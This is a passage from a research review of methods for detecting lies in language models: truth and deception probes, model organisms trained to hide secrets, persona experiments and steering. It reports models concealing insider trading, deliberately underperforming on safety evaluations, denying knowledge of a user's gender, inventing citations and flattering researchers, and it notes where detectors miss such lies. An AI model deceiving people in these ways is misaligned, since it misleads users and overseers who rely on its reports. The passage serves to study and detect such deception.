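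Later researchers moved from studying statements in a list to studying answers in a conversation. Von Klinski and colleagues trained one truth probe on bare statements and another on the same statements presented as a chatbot's replies, using activations from the reply's final token. They tested both on answers that Llama-3.3-70B gave either normally or in character, for instance as a flat-earther. The first probe's AUROC was 0.628 and the second's was 0.899.

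The labels also changed. The deception probe began when Andy Zou and colleagues placed identical statements after an instruction to be honest or an instruction to be untruthful, and compared the activations.

### From blue whales to insider trading

The best-known deception probes come from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues trained them on Llama-3.3-70B with two sets of examples.

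The first set adapts Zou's method. The researchers instruct the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world in one case and a dishonest person in the other, then write the same reply themselves for both. They train the probe on every token except the last five. In Natarajan and colleagues' example, the training text therefore includes "The blue whale is the" but not the "largest" or "smallest" that comes next.

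The second set contains short role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or deceive someone. On this set, the probe learns to predict whether the model's reply was honest or deceptive.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tried the probes on much more elaborate deception, including a model concealing insider trading and a model deliberately underperforming on a safety evaluation. The AUROCs across their tests ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary chat replies, they reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) describes this as a transfer from instructed to spontaneous deception. That is more impressive than a high score on familiar lies, because a sentence about whales and a concealed stock trade have little wording in common.

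They may share something other than falsehood, though. In the first training set, the model's words are the same under both instructions, and the part that could be false is missing. The probe therefore learned what changes in the activations when the model is instructed to be dishonest, and can't have learned what a false statement looks like there. That change may include an intention to mislead, which is well worth detecting but isn't what the first prediction is about.

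Jayabahu works out how far apart the two labels can be. Suppose a model lies at rate d₁ when told to be honest and at rate d₂ when told to deceive, and that half the examples have each instruction. The label "told to deceive" then matches "actually lied" in a share of cases equal to

½[(1 − d₁) + d₂].

If d₁ is 10% and d₂ is 70%, the share is ½(0.9 + 0.7) = 80%, so a fifth of the examples have the wrong label for a lie detector. Jayabahu also inserted replies that made no claim about the secret value, so none could be a lie. Probes could still detect which instruction the model had received.

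How well a probe transfers also depends a lot on the model and the kind of deception. Natarajan and colleagues used the standard pair of instructions to train a probe on Gemma-2-9B. Its AUROC was 0.984 on a game in which the prompt explicitly calls for lying, but 0.518 on deliberate underperformance and 0.374, worse than guessing, on questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. They trained about 2,000 probes to find out why results varied so much. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation, while the layer, the facts and the choice of tokens each accounted for less than 3%.

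Instructions about being dishonest under pressure raised the MASK result to 0.697. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that different kinds of deception need different probes. If the difference lies in the model and not just in the probes, it counts against the prediction that one process serves several forms of dishonesty. But each pair of instructions also has its own vocabulary and tone, and a probe may do well on a test because the prompts happen to sound similar to its instructions. The team also used the test results to choose the best probe for each kind of deception, which biases the scores upward. When they used separate data to choose a single probe for everything, the average AUROC rose only from 0.689 to 0.721.

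Cooney and colleagues tested the instruction-based probe on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.84 on lies induced by prompts, and tended to do better on more capable models. It did far worse on models trained to lie about a secret.

### When one answer in a hundred is a lie

Cooney and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute also tried to reproduce the 96% figure, but could do so only by copying what looks like a mistake in the published code. A probe scores every token, and a reply's score is the average over its tokens. The threshold should therefore be set from the scores of replies to get false alarms on 1% of them, but the code used the scores of individual tokens, pooled across all the replies.

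In a made-up example, 97 ordinary 300-token replies all score low, and three curt 10-token replies score high. Only 30 of the 29,130 tokens score high, about 0.1%, so a threshold that 1% of tokens exceed falls among the low scores. All three curt replies exceed it, and the false-alarm rate is 3% of replies instead of 1%.

Correcting the threshold lowered the detection rate on the role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%. Cooney and colleagues give a corrected rate for that test only. The correction does not affect the AUROCs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that detection rates at a fixed threshold could shift a lot with a small change, such as using a different layer.

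If 100 of 10,000 answers are lies, the probe's 73.2% detection rate means it catches about 73 of them. It also flags 1% of the 9,900 honest answers, which is 99. So 73 of its 172 flags, or 42%, are correct. The table repeats the calculation for other cases, including the detection rate that *AgentDecept* gives for falsification by AI agents.

| Share of answers that are lies | Detection rate at 1% false alarms | Lies flagged per 10,000 answers | Honest answers flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
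|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 96% (original figure) | 96 | 99 | 49% |
| 1 in 100 | 73.2% (corrected figure) | 73 | 99 | 42% |
| 1 in 100 | 18.9% (*AgentDecept*) | 19 | 99 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 73.2% | 7 | 100 | 7% |
| 1 in 2 | 73.2% | 3,660 | 50 | 99% |

Most experiments resemble the last row, with lies making up about half the answers, which is why the problem is easy to overlook. The correction hardly changes how reliable a flag is. It mainly raises the number of missed lies, from 4 in 100 to 27 in 100. Flags become unreliable mostly because lies are rare, so a researcher who ran this probe over ordinary conversations to collect spontaneous lies would collect more honest answers than lies.

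Even 42% may be optimistic, because the 1% false-alarm rate applies to ordinary chat. Natarajan and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes of this type often flagged fiction and harmless role-play.

### When the prompt does not contain the truth

A probe that reads a fact stated in the prompt may be reading a copy of the prompt, as Jayabahu's access-flag game showed. Evidence about what a model believes has to come from lies about things it learned outside the prompt. To separate these cases, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on about 153,000 conversations, about half of which contain a falsehood, usually one that contradicts something established earlier in the text. They then tested the probes on falsehoods that nobody could identify from the text alone.

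In one test, they asked multiple-choice questions and kept those that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten. They then added a hint, supposedly from an answer key, that pointed to a different answer. They sampled each question repeatedly until they had one response in which the model stuck to its original answer and one in which it switched. Finally, they appended a question such as "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?" and recorded the activations as the model processed a reply they had written for it.

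For the Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the best probe separated the two kinds of response almost perfectly. Plain linear probes did worse than probes that combined many layers and tokens. However, checking how likely each of these models was to answer the last question with an admission worked about as well as the best probe, so in these larger models the probe recovered information that their answers also tended to reveal.

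This comes closer to the first prediction than the instruction-based probes do, since the prompt never says what the model originally believed. But a model that switches may have concluded that the answer key was right, in which case its new answer is sincere. Also, only the switched answers agree with the hint, so a probe could separate them from the others by checking for that agreement, without using any belief about the subject.

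Hollinsworth and colleagues also studied falsehoods that no experimenter had induced. They used 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often repeat the government's position, and had another model label each answer truthful or deceptive. Every probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. Some questions probably drew more false answers than others, so here too a probe might have succeeded just by learning to recognize those questions.

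### Lies in a game of Among Us

In the computer game Among Us, two impostors hide among five crewmates on a spaceship. The impostors try to kill the crewmates without being noticed, and when a body is found, the players discuss what happened and vote on whom to eject. In the paper *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had language models play a text version of the game. They gave each model the rules and a role but no examples of deception, so an impostor had to come up with its own lies.

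They trained linear probes at the middle layer of Phi-4, a Microsoft model, using statements paired with honest and dishonest instructions. They then applied the probes to the game, where another model had rated each move separately for lying and for deception. Against these ratings, the probes' AUROC was 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception. The probes' training data did not include the game, so this is another case of successful transfer, here to much richer lies than a false answer to a trivia question.

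The deception label nearly coincides with being an impostor. Crewmates almost never lie, and each impostor's prompt begins by telling the model that it is an impostor. A probe that detected only whether a player has a hostile role would score very well for deception and a little worse for lying, because impostors sometimes tell the truth to gain trust. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found this pattern, but a probe for the intention to mislead would also produce it. Comparing impostors' lies with true statements by the same impostors would be more informative, because the role would be constant.

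Golechha and Garriga-Alonso tested the probes trained on dishonest instructions on false answers to factual questions, given without any instruction to be dishonest, and the probes failed. The researchers suggest that the model is not trying to deceive anyone in that case. The failure supports the distinction between the two kinds of probe. It also means that the high scores in the game are not evidence that the model represents falsehood.

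They also tried features from sparse autoencoders. A feature labeled as promoting honesty separated impostors from crewmates with an AUROC of 0.967. One labeled "contexts involving deception" scored 0.182, so it was usually more active for crewmates than for impostors. They suggest that this feature responds to talk about deception, and crewmates spend their meetings discussing who might be lying.

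### Comparing a liar with a model that learned only wrong answers

In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) tried to separate lying from being wrong by training two versions of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The first learned to answer questions correctly unless they came with a trigger word, in which case it learned to give a wrong answer. The second learned only the wrong answers. Both can produce the same false answer, but only the first has also learned the true one. If their activations differ, the reason can't simply be that the answer is false.

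Nyoma compared them with a measure called residual rank. At each layer, the vectors for all the tokens of a text form the rows of a matrix H. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, and its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … give the strength of each pattern. Residual rank is the share of the total strength that lies outside the strongest k patterns:

RR(H, k) = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σₖ) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + …).

Nyoma sets k to 8 and averages over the layers. If k were 2, a matrix with singular values 10, 6, 2 and 2 would have a residual rank of 1 − 16/20 = 0.2, and one with 7, 5, 4 and 4 would have 1 − 12/20 = 0.4. The second matrix is harder to summarize with a few patterns. Nyoma takes a high value as a sign that several things are competing in the model's activations.

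| Model | Honest answer | Lie after the trigger | Wrong answer from the model that learned only those |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.076 | 0.165 | 0.077 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.082 | 0.178 | 0.078 |

The lies had 2.1 to 2.3 times the residual rank of the identical wrong answers. Nyoma concludes that the difference reflects a conflict between what the model knows and what it outputs.

The design is good, but the trigger word confounds the comparison because only the lying model's questions contain it. A matrix can't have more nonzero singular values than it has rows, so a ten-token question leaves at most two outside the top eight, and a twelve-token question leaves at most four. For questions this short, an extra word could noticeably raise the residual rank without any conflict. The two conditions without the trigger have almost the same residual rank, even though one produces true answers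 and the other false ones. Putting the trigger before the second model's questions too would show whether it explains the difference. It is also unclear whether the second model lacks a representation of the truth. GPT-2 may have learned some of these facts in its original training, and learning wrong answers does not necessarily erase them.

Nyoma found a similar difference in three newer models without training them to lie. Nyoma gave each model a story in which the true answer was wrong and instructed it to stay in character. Residual rank was 1.4 to 2.6 times as high as for honest answers to the same questions, and it was higher for every fact. These prompts were longer than the honest ones, so for one model Nyoma padded the honest prompts with repetitions of "Note:" until the lengths matched. The ratio dropped from 1.49 to 1.33, but residual rank was still higher for the lie on all 20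 facts. Length therefore doesn't fully explain the difference, although a repeated word probably adds less variety to the activations than a story does.

Nyoma also tested whether adding the average difference between lies and honest answers to the activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B would turn true answers into lies, and whether subtracting it would turn lies into true answers. Neither worked on any of the eight facts tested. Adding it seemed to work on all eight at first because Nyoma had counted every answer without the correct word as a lie, but the answers were mostly nonsense, such as "Snowfall" in place of Everest. In GPT-2 small, a similar intervention raised the average number of correct answers from 7.7 to 10 out of 20. The direction that best separates lies from honest answers may therefore have little to do with how the model produces them.

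All of these experiments are small. The GPT-2 versions learned 25 facts and were tested on 20 new ones, and the largest model had 7 billion parameters. A linear probe trained on lies about geography detected lies about science and history perfectly, but there were only 12 facts per subject. Every lie also used the same story prompt, while every honest answer followed a short direct question, so the probe may have learned to recognize the prompt, as Nyoma acknowledges. Probes tested on a different model family and a different way of inducing lies at once reached an average AUROC of 0.82.

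### Conflict in people and competing answers in a text

When Greene and Paxton's dishonest participants went against their habit and told the truth, they showed signs of conflict: they answered more slowly and had more brain activity related to control. Residual rank doesn't measure anything like this delay or effort. A model like GPT-2 does the same amount of computation for a token whether the answer is easy or hard, and a high residual rank only means that its activations are varied.

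This variety may simply arise because the story prompts mention the true answer and also call for a false one, so the activations have two answers to encode. Similarly, a person reading aloud a sentence that names both Paris and Lyon would have both cities in mind without lying or feeling any conflict.

Another of Nyoma's experiments partly answers this objection. The prompt put the model in a bluffing game where it had to make the user believe something false, but didn't supply a false answer. Qwen2.5-7B knew the truth and lied about 24 of 35 facts, and Phi-3-mini did so about 11. Every lie had a higher residual rank than the true answer the same model gave when asked to help a teammate. So the effect doesn't require a false answer in the prompt, but it could still come from the instruction to bluff, which the teammate prompt lacks. Nyoma left out the facts the models didn't lie about. Any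 that they knew and answered truthfully despite the instruction would make a better comparison, because the lies and the truthful answers would come from the same prompt.

Residual rank also rises when a model is unsure of the answer, so a high value does not by itself show that the model is overriding a default. In the smallest of the newer models, residual rank averaged 0.176 when the model was right, 0.208 when it was wrong by mistake and 0.227 when it lied. The difference between lies and mistakes was clearer in the two larger models.

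Reversing Nyoma's training, so that the model normally gives wrong answers and gives correct ones after the trigger, would test the resemblance to people more directly. If the conflict is like that of Greene and Paxton's dishonest participants, residual rank should rise for the honest answers. If it still rises for the lies, the rise has more to do with falsehood than with going against a habit. A meaningless trigger that doesn't change the answers would show how much of the rise comes from the extra word.

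## Whether probes track belief, role or wording

Testing a lie detector requires examples correctly labeled as lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody yet has enough such examples for language models. Calling a false answer deceptive means making a claim about what the model believes and wants, and both are hard to establish.

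### The circularity in the labels

A model that keeps up a lie when questioned won't reveal what it believes. Researchers have to look for evidence of the belief elsewhere, such as in another conversation or the model's written reasoning, and assume that the model still holds it while lying. As Cooney and colleagues acknowledge, this means researchers can test new detectors only on lies that some other method can already catch.

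Suppose a model tells 100 lies, and researchers can confirm the contrary belief behind 60 of them. A new detector catches 54 of those 60 but only 10 of the other 40. The researchers would report a detection rate of 90%, and they couldn't tell from their data that the real rate is 64%.

Smith and colleagues describe three ways a label can be wrong. One is that the model may be acting on reflex. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden has misled its owner, but it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an obviously skeptical owner, it probably isn't thinking about what the owner believes. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may not be trying to make Alice believe anything. People lie less when the listener can check, so a reflex that ignored the listener would not resemble human lying, even if a probe could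 detect it perfectly.

The model may also be writing fiction. A prompt from the MASK benchmark casts the model as a Secret Service agent who guards a facility under the White House and must hide a security breach from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that everything was secure, but it surrounded the lie with descriptions of the agent's posture and steady voice, as in a novel. When Smith and colleagues asked it who was most likely to write such prompts, it often guessed AI researchers. In another test, a user says that the right answer to a multiple-choice question will help build a bioweapon. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, sometimes chose a wrong answer and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan, so it probably wasn't trying to make the user believe that answer.

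Finally, the prompt may have changed what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, Alibaba's model, they found it very hard to make it say otherwise. After the MASK prompts, by contrast, telling it to stop role-playing almost always worked. They suspect that Gemini believed the Qwen prompt, which was more plausible than the MASK prompts. If so, Gemini was mistaken when it said it was Qwen, rather than lying.

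Asking a model more questions can't fully settle whether a probe tracks belief, role or wording. In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a model can base its answer on anything in the prompt, including the question meant to reveal its real opinion. They note that experiments on people have a similar problem, because participants draw conclusions from how an experimenter words a question.

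### Possible ways around it

Smith and colleagues think that several remedies help but that none solves the problem. Researchers could look for any statement the model knows to be false, rather than for an intent to deceive. Such statements are easier to produce, but labeling them still requires knowing what the model believes. Researchers could also rely on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. This worked well for the models of 2025, which struggled to carry out complicated deception without writing down a plan. But a detector tested only on cases where the model wrote down its deception may have learned to detect the written reasoning rather than the deception itself.

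Researchers can also train a belief into a model, for instance with invented documents that present a false fact as true. They then have to check whether the model accepted the fact, because models sometimes don't, especially when it is implausible. Studying agents gives better evidence because an agent's actions can contradict its words, but in realistic tasks its actions have more possible explanations. A detector trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones, but nobody can confirm that without verified examples of strategic lies.

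A model's activations may not contain a separate representation of belief for a probe to find. Smith and colleagues hold that a model has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it helps predict its behavior. A model could have a belief in this sense without any direction in its activations that represents it. The prediction that a lying model represents its statement as false is more demanding, because it requires something inside the model that corresponds to the truth and affects the answer.

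### Thirteen models with a secret

Cooney and colleagues tried to produce lies with a verifiable belief behind each one. They used 13 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show a behavior so that researchers can study it. To make them, they trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, which both write out their reasoning, on each of seven hidden behaviors. They dropped one of the 14 combinations because the model didn't lie consistently enough.

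Two of the behaviors are treating the user as a woman and treating the user as a man, in both cases while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. A third is deliberately making mistakes on math questions in English but not in other languages. The remaining four are inventing citations about AI safety, praising the work of users who seem to be Anthropic researchers, promoting itself over rival models, and steering users away from requests that could harm animals.

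To train each model, the researchers wrote a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) describing the behavior and how to deny it. They recorded the model's reasoning and answers under this prompt, using about 2,000 questions written for the purpose and some ordinary trivia. Another model made small corrections to these records, and the researchers then trained the model on them with the system prompt removed. The trained model behaves as the prompt described without having the prompt in its input, so a probe that succeeds on it can't be detecting the prompt's text.

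Cooney and colleagues were looking for responses like those of the model that used the feminine verb form in French. When a user asks whether it believes the user is male or female, the model writes in its reasoning that the user is female and that it should deny knowing this. It then tells the user that it has no information about their gender. The researchers discarded responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief.

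The researchers had trained the models to write such reasoning, so the models might only have been reciting it. To check, the researchers also used new questions where the belief was relevant but nobody asked about it, such as the French translation. The gender models used the expected gender in 60% of these cases when built on Qwen3.5 and 78% when built on Qwen3.6. The models that underperform at math reasoned about doing so on 94% of new math questions. An earlier model meant to treat every user as a woman assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

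That earlier model was among the better ones. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of open model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Many were versions of Llama-3.3-70B, which doesn't report reliably on itself. The ordinary version, which has no secret, should have answered no to 22 questions about hidden goals and training, but it answered yes to 4 of them, including whether it had a hidden objective. When a detector fails on such a model, the detector may be poor or the model may not be lying.

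### Four detectors on prompted and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on these models and on lies induced by prompts. Two are probes, namely their own follow-up probe, which is applied to the model's reply to "did you lie in the last message?", and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' instruction-based probe. The unrelated-questions classifier uses how strongly the model leans toward yes or no on each of 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the possible lie, and doesn't use activations. The reasoning judge is another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which is given the model's reasoning and answer and rates its confidence that the model lied.

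Three of the four did much worse on the trained lies:

| Detector | Median balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Median balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-based probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated-questions classifier | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The researchers fitted each of these detectors separately to each trained model, so the drop doesn't come from a mismatch between probe and model. Part of the drop seems to come from the threshold. The instruction-based probe still scored a lie above an honest answer about three times in four, but its balanced accuracy was close to chance. Its threshold came from ordinary chat, and most answers to questions about the model's own secrets, honest or not, probably fell on the same side of it.

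The reasoning judge did best on the trained models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the design favored it. The researchers had kept only responses whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief, so the judge had written evidence of every lie in the test. If the set had included lies that left no trace in the reasoning, the judge would probably have missed many of them. Its 0.82 is therefore not evidence that reading a model's reasoning is generally better than reading its activations.

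To find out whether training had caused the probes' decline, Cooney and colleagues put the gender secret in the system prompt of a Qwen3.5-27B that hadn't had this training. The instruction-based probe and the unrelated-questions classifier again did no better than guessing, with balanced accuracies of 0.50 and 0.51. They apparently fail on this kind of secret whether the model learns it from training or from a prompt. The follow-up probe reached 0.85 with the prompted secret, so training probably caused its lower score on trained secrets.

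All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models when prompts induced the lies. Across the 31 open models, the rank correlation between a detector's accuracy and a general index of capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. Cooney and colleagues take this as some evidence that more capable models represent their own honesty in a more accessible way. More capable models may also be more thorough in following an instruction to lie, which would make their lies easier to detect without any change in how they represent truth. The judge's results may simply reflect how much reasoning it had to read. It scored 0.98 on Kimi K2.6, a strong Chinese model, and 0.53 on Llama-3.3-70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning by default. Nobody has yet measured the trend for lies that models were trained to tell.

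### Flat-earthers and square brackets

Giving a model a persona is another way to separate what it normally treats as true from what it says. Von Klinski and colleagues gave 15 personas, including a flat-earther, a Ptolemaic astronomer and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*, to Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model answered 1,486 questions once as an ordinary assistant and once in character, for 8,916 responses in total. The researchers kept only questions that the assistant answered correctly and the character answered falsely.

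A probe could tell these true and false answers apart by their prompts alone, since every false answer follows a persona's prompt and every true one follows the assistant's. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which both answers follow the persona's prompt. The flat-earther, for example, is made to say both that the Earth is flat and that it is round. They evaluated eight probes from earlier work and an adapted version of one of them.

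They also built three sets of examples to find out what might be misleading the probes. In one, the prompt shows a scoring rule that rewards false answers, which makes the false answer more likely. In another, the model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but may or may not say so. In the last, which concerns compliance with instructions, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The probe scores two replies: "(13)", which is true but breaks the formatting rule, and "[11]", which is false but follows it.

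The table gives AUROCs for some of the probes on Llama-3.3-70B. Here a high AUROC means the probe rates true answers as more honest than false ones.

| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the persona's prompt | True answer breaks the formatting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill's version) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
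| Replies to "did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Role-play with a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| True and false statements as a chatbot's replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict facts in the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

On the sums, all the earlier probes scored below 0.5 except one, which scored 0.956 here but 0.000 on Nora's beliefs. The others usually rated a wrong sum in the right brackets as more honest than a right sum in the wrong brackets, so they can't have been relying mainly on whether the model believed the answer. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that probes learn to detect disobedience because models are trained to be honest, which means a false statement usually breaks an instruction too.

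They trained their new probe on simple true and false statements and on questions with an instruction to answer wrongly. On those questions, the false answer is both the obedient and the more likely one, so obedience and likelihood no longer indicate truth. They acknowledge that the probe's perfect score on the sums is unsurprising, because they designed the training examples to separate truth from obedience and likelihood. Its high scores on personas are more informative, since the training examples contained no flat-earthers or astrologers.

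The follow-up probe's score of 0.328 may be less of a failure than it looks. A probe that detects insincerity relative to the current role should flag a flat-earther who says that the Earth is round. But the same probe scored 0.993 on Nora's sums, where it tracked the truth rather than her private belief. So if it does track the role, it tracks what the character is supposed to say more than what the character believes. On Gemma 4, the probe was nearly perfect on all three special sets but scored only 0.171 on the shared persona prompts, which suggests that something else about the personas also causes errors.

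### Does the model come to believe its role?

These probes give conflicting results on whether an in-character falsehood is represented as false inside the model. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), Sturgeon, Africa and Black tried to measure this directly with 15 historical personas, ten of them real people. For each persona, they compared falsehoods the persona would have believed with falsehoods on the same topics that the persona would have rejected. Charles Darwin, for example, would have accepted that an invisible aether carries light waves but rejected other falsehoods about physics. If playing Darwin changes what the model treats as true, a probe should score the falsehoods he would have accepted as more true than those he would have rejected.

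They did, for all 15 personas, when the researchers used a prompt to assign the role. But the probe didn't come to score the accepted falsehoods like truths. On a scale where 0 is the probe's average score for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones, training Llama-3.3-70B on 300 in-character answers raised their scores by only 0.05. When the researchers made the trained model assert one of its character's beliefs and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree," it stood by the claim only 14.2% of the time.

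A more thorough method, which trains the model on a written description of the character's outlook and on self-descriptions in that character's voice, raised the probe's reading on the accepted falsehoods by 0.124. The model then defended them 62.3% of the time. Sturgeon and colleagues also tested emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it misbehave much more widely. This raised the reading by 0.28 on falsehoods that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible, and the model defended 56% of the claims it was tested on. The model defended claims at similar rates after both methods, but the probe's readings changed by quite different amounts, although the claims were different too.

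Von Klinski and colleagues object that the statements in this study appeared as the user's words, so it is unclear whether the model would have generated them itself. Sturgeon and colleagues report that presenting the statements as the model's own words made no significant difference, though the model still hadn't generated them.

Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked whether a truth probe's readings have anything to do with a model's answers. When told to answer as a European scholar living in 1500, models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) said that 41% to 89% of the falsehoods believed at that time were true, compared with 3% to 6% without the role. The probe's readings moved in the same direction. This would fit the role changing what the model treats as true and thereby changing its answer, but doesn't establish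 it.

Ghosh tested this by removing the truth direction from the activations, which reduced the role's effect on the answers by only 0% to 13%. For example, if a role raised the share of falsehoods the model calls true from 5% to 65%, a 13% reduction would lower that share only to 57%. He then fitted another truth probe at the position where the model produces its answer. Its readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but removing its direction reduced the role's effect by only 1% to 18%.

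This doesn't necessarily conflict with the small changes that Sturgeon and colleagues found, because a probe's readings of a character's beliefs can move toward true and still remain on the false side. Both results suggest that a model can answer in character without treating the character's beliefs as true.

The ablation does not rule out other explanations. The model may hold the same information in several directions, or in a form that no weighted sum can extract. The role might also change the truth direction itself. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that the direction for a trait such as assertiveness differs between personas. If the truth direction does too, removing the ordinary assistant's version could leave the scholar's in place. Ghosh is fairly confident that the effect is real but less sure of the mechanism. The result concerns how a role changes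 an answer, so the truth direction might still matter when a model answers as itself.

### Is an in-character falsehood a lie?

Von Klinski and colleagues count a persona's false statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. They do so because a user who reads that the Moon landing was staged gets the same false information whatever caused the model to write it. By this standard, a flat-earther persona lies when it says the Earth is flat, even if playing the role has completely changed what the model treats as true.

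That is too broad for a comparison with human liars. A person who sincerely changes their mind isn't lying, and neither is an actor who claims to be the Prince of Denmark, because the audience knows it's a play. A persona's false statement resembles a human lie only if the model still represents it as false during that conversation and presents it to someone as true. The small changes that Sturgeon and colleagues measured suggest that a model playing a role often still represents its false statements as false.

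The second depends on the user. A user who asked the model to play a flat-earther knows it is acting, as the theater audience does, but one who can't see the system prompt may well be deceived. None of these persona studies varied whether the user knew about the role. If a model treated both users alike, its false statements would be more like a performance than an attempt to mislead.

### Whether one probe can cover several kinds of lie

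Liars' Bench, which Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025, includes prompted and trained lies in six scenarios. In one, the prompt openly calls for lying. In another, the model has been trained to hide its assumption about the user's gender, and in a third, it does badly on a quiz when the question contains a certain kind of phrase. The instruction-based probe and the unrelated-questions classifier performed close to chance in many of these settings.

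However, some answers labeled as lies may not be lies. One scenario uses the multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects. When Cooney and colleagues had a model check the full question set, it found that 20% of the questions had a wrong official answer, 8% had several possible answers and 2% had no correct answer. Liars' Bench also counts a false statement as a lie if the model shows the contrary belief in any context, even if it might not hold that belief while making the statement. Mislabeled answers would lower the measured accuracy of even a perfect lie detector.

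To match probes to particular kinds of lie, Natarajan and colleagues wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, exaggeration and concealment, and seven sets of control instructions. When they picked the best of the resulting probes for each of their ten tests, the average AUROC rose from 0.689 to 0.797. For example, a probe based on concealment detected deliberate underperformance better than the generic probe did. The matching probe also often beat the generic one on artificial examples where they knew the kind of deception in advance and could choose the probe before seeing the results. On Llama-3.3-70B, the choice of instructions explained 71.0% of the variation in the probes' performance, almost the same as on the small Gemma model.

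If a probe trained on one kind of lie fails on another, that doesn't by itself show that different processes produce the two. A probe that detects disobedience would work on lies that break the model's instructions and fail on lies that the instructions demand, even if the same process produced both. Successful transfer is also ambiguous, because such a probe would work on lies produced by unrelated processes if they all broke an instruction.

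The follow-up probe's results on the gender secret are easier to interpret, because the secret and the question stay the same and only how the model learned the secret changes. The probe detected the lie well when the secret came from a prompt and less well when it came from training. Lies with the same content may therefore differ inside a model depending on how it learned the secret. But training could have changed how the model answers "did you lie?" without changing how it lies.

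Smith and colleagues expect simple, reflexive kinds of deception to have separate mechanisms. They also describe how more sophisticated deception could lack a common internal sign. A chess program may often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way so that another can strike, without any component that represents such attacks, because it finds each one by searching for good moves. If a model's lies arose in the same way, each as the best available option in its situation, a probe might find nothing that they all share, even though the same general process produced them.

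## Changing activations to see whether lying changes

A probe can read whether a statement is true from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use that information. Suppose a model encodes a statement's truth in two numbers, h₁ and h₂, each +1 for true and −1 for false. Its later layers use only h₂ to produce the answer. A probe that reads h₁ will always be right, but only reversing the sign of h₂ reverses the model's answers. Reversing h₁ leaves them unchanged.

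In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a probe could tell moderately well from Gemma-2-2B's activations whether a number was odd or even, but steering along the probe's direction hardly changed how likely the model was to say "odd". When the researchers converted the direction into scores for tokens, "odd" ranked 13,440th out of about 256,000. Across 27 concepts, however, steering usually had a larger effect on those that were easier to read (a rank correlation of 0.86). A probe that reads a concept well is therefore some reason to suspect that its direction affects the model's output, which an intervention can test.

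Researchers can add a state to a model's activations (steering) to test whether it is enough to change behavior, or remove it (ablation) to test whether the behavior depends on it. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) reports a fairly clear success with steering. The researchers took the average difference between AI agents' activations in honest and deceptive runs, and added it during 264 runs they predicted would turn deceptive. Without steering, 216 of these runs were deceptive. Steering made 121 of those 216 honest and only 7 unusable. Changing other directions has affected behavior much less. Nyoma could not turn lies into honest answers with a direction that separated the two well, and Ghosh removed a truth direction without much changing the answers a model gave in character.

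### How an intervention can mislead

Strong steering damages a model's output, which can hide a real effect or create a false one. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, the researchers steered a model toward deception on prompts that did not ask for any, and another model rated the results:

| Steering strength | Deception score | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.2 | 100 |
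| 0.5 | 36.2 | 98 |
| 1 | 45.9 | 93 |
| 1.5 | 29.0 | 68 |

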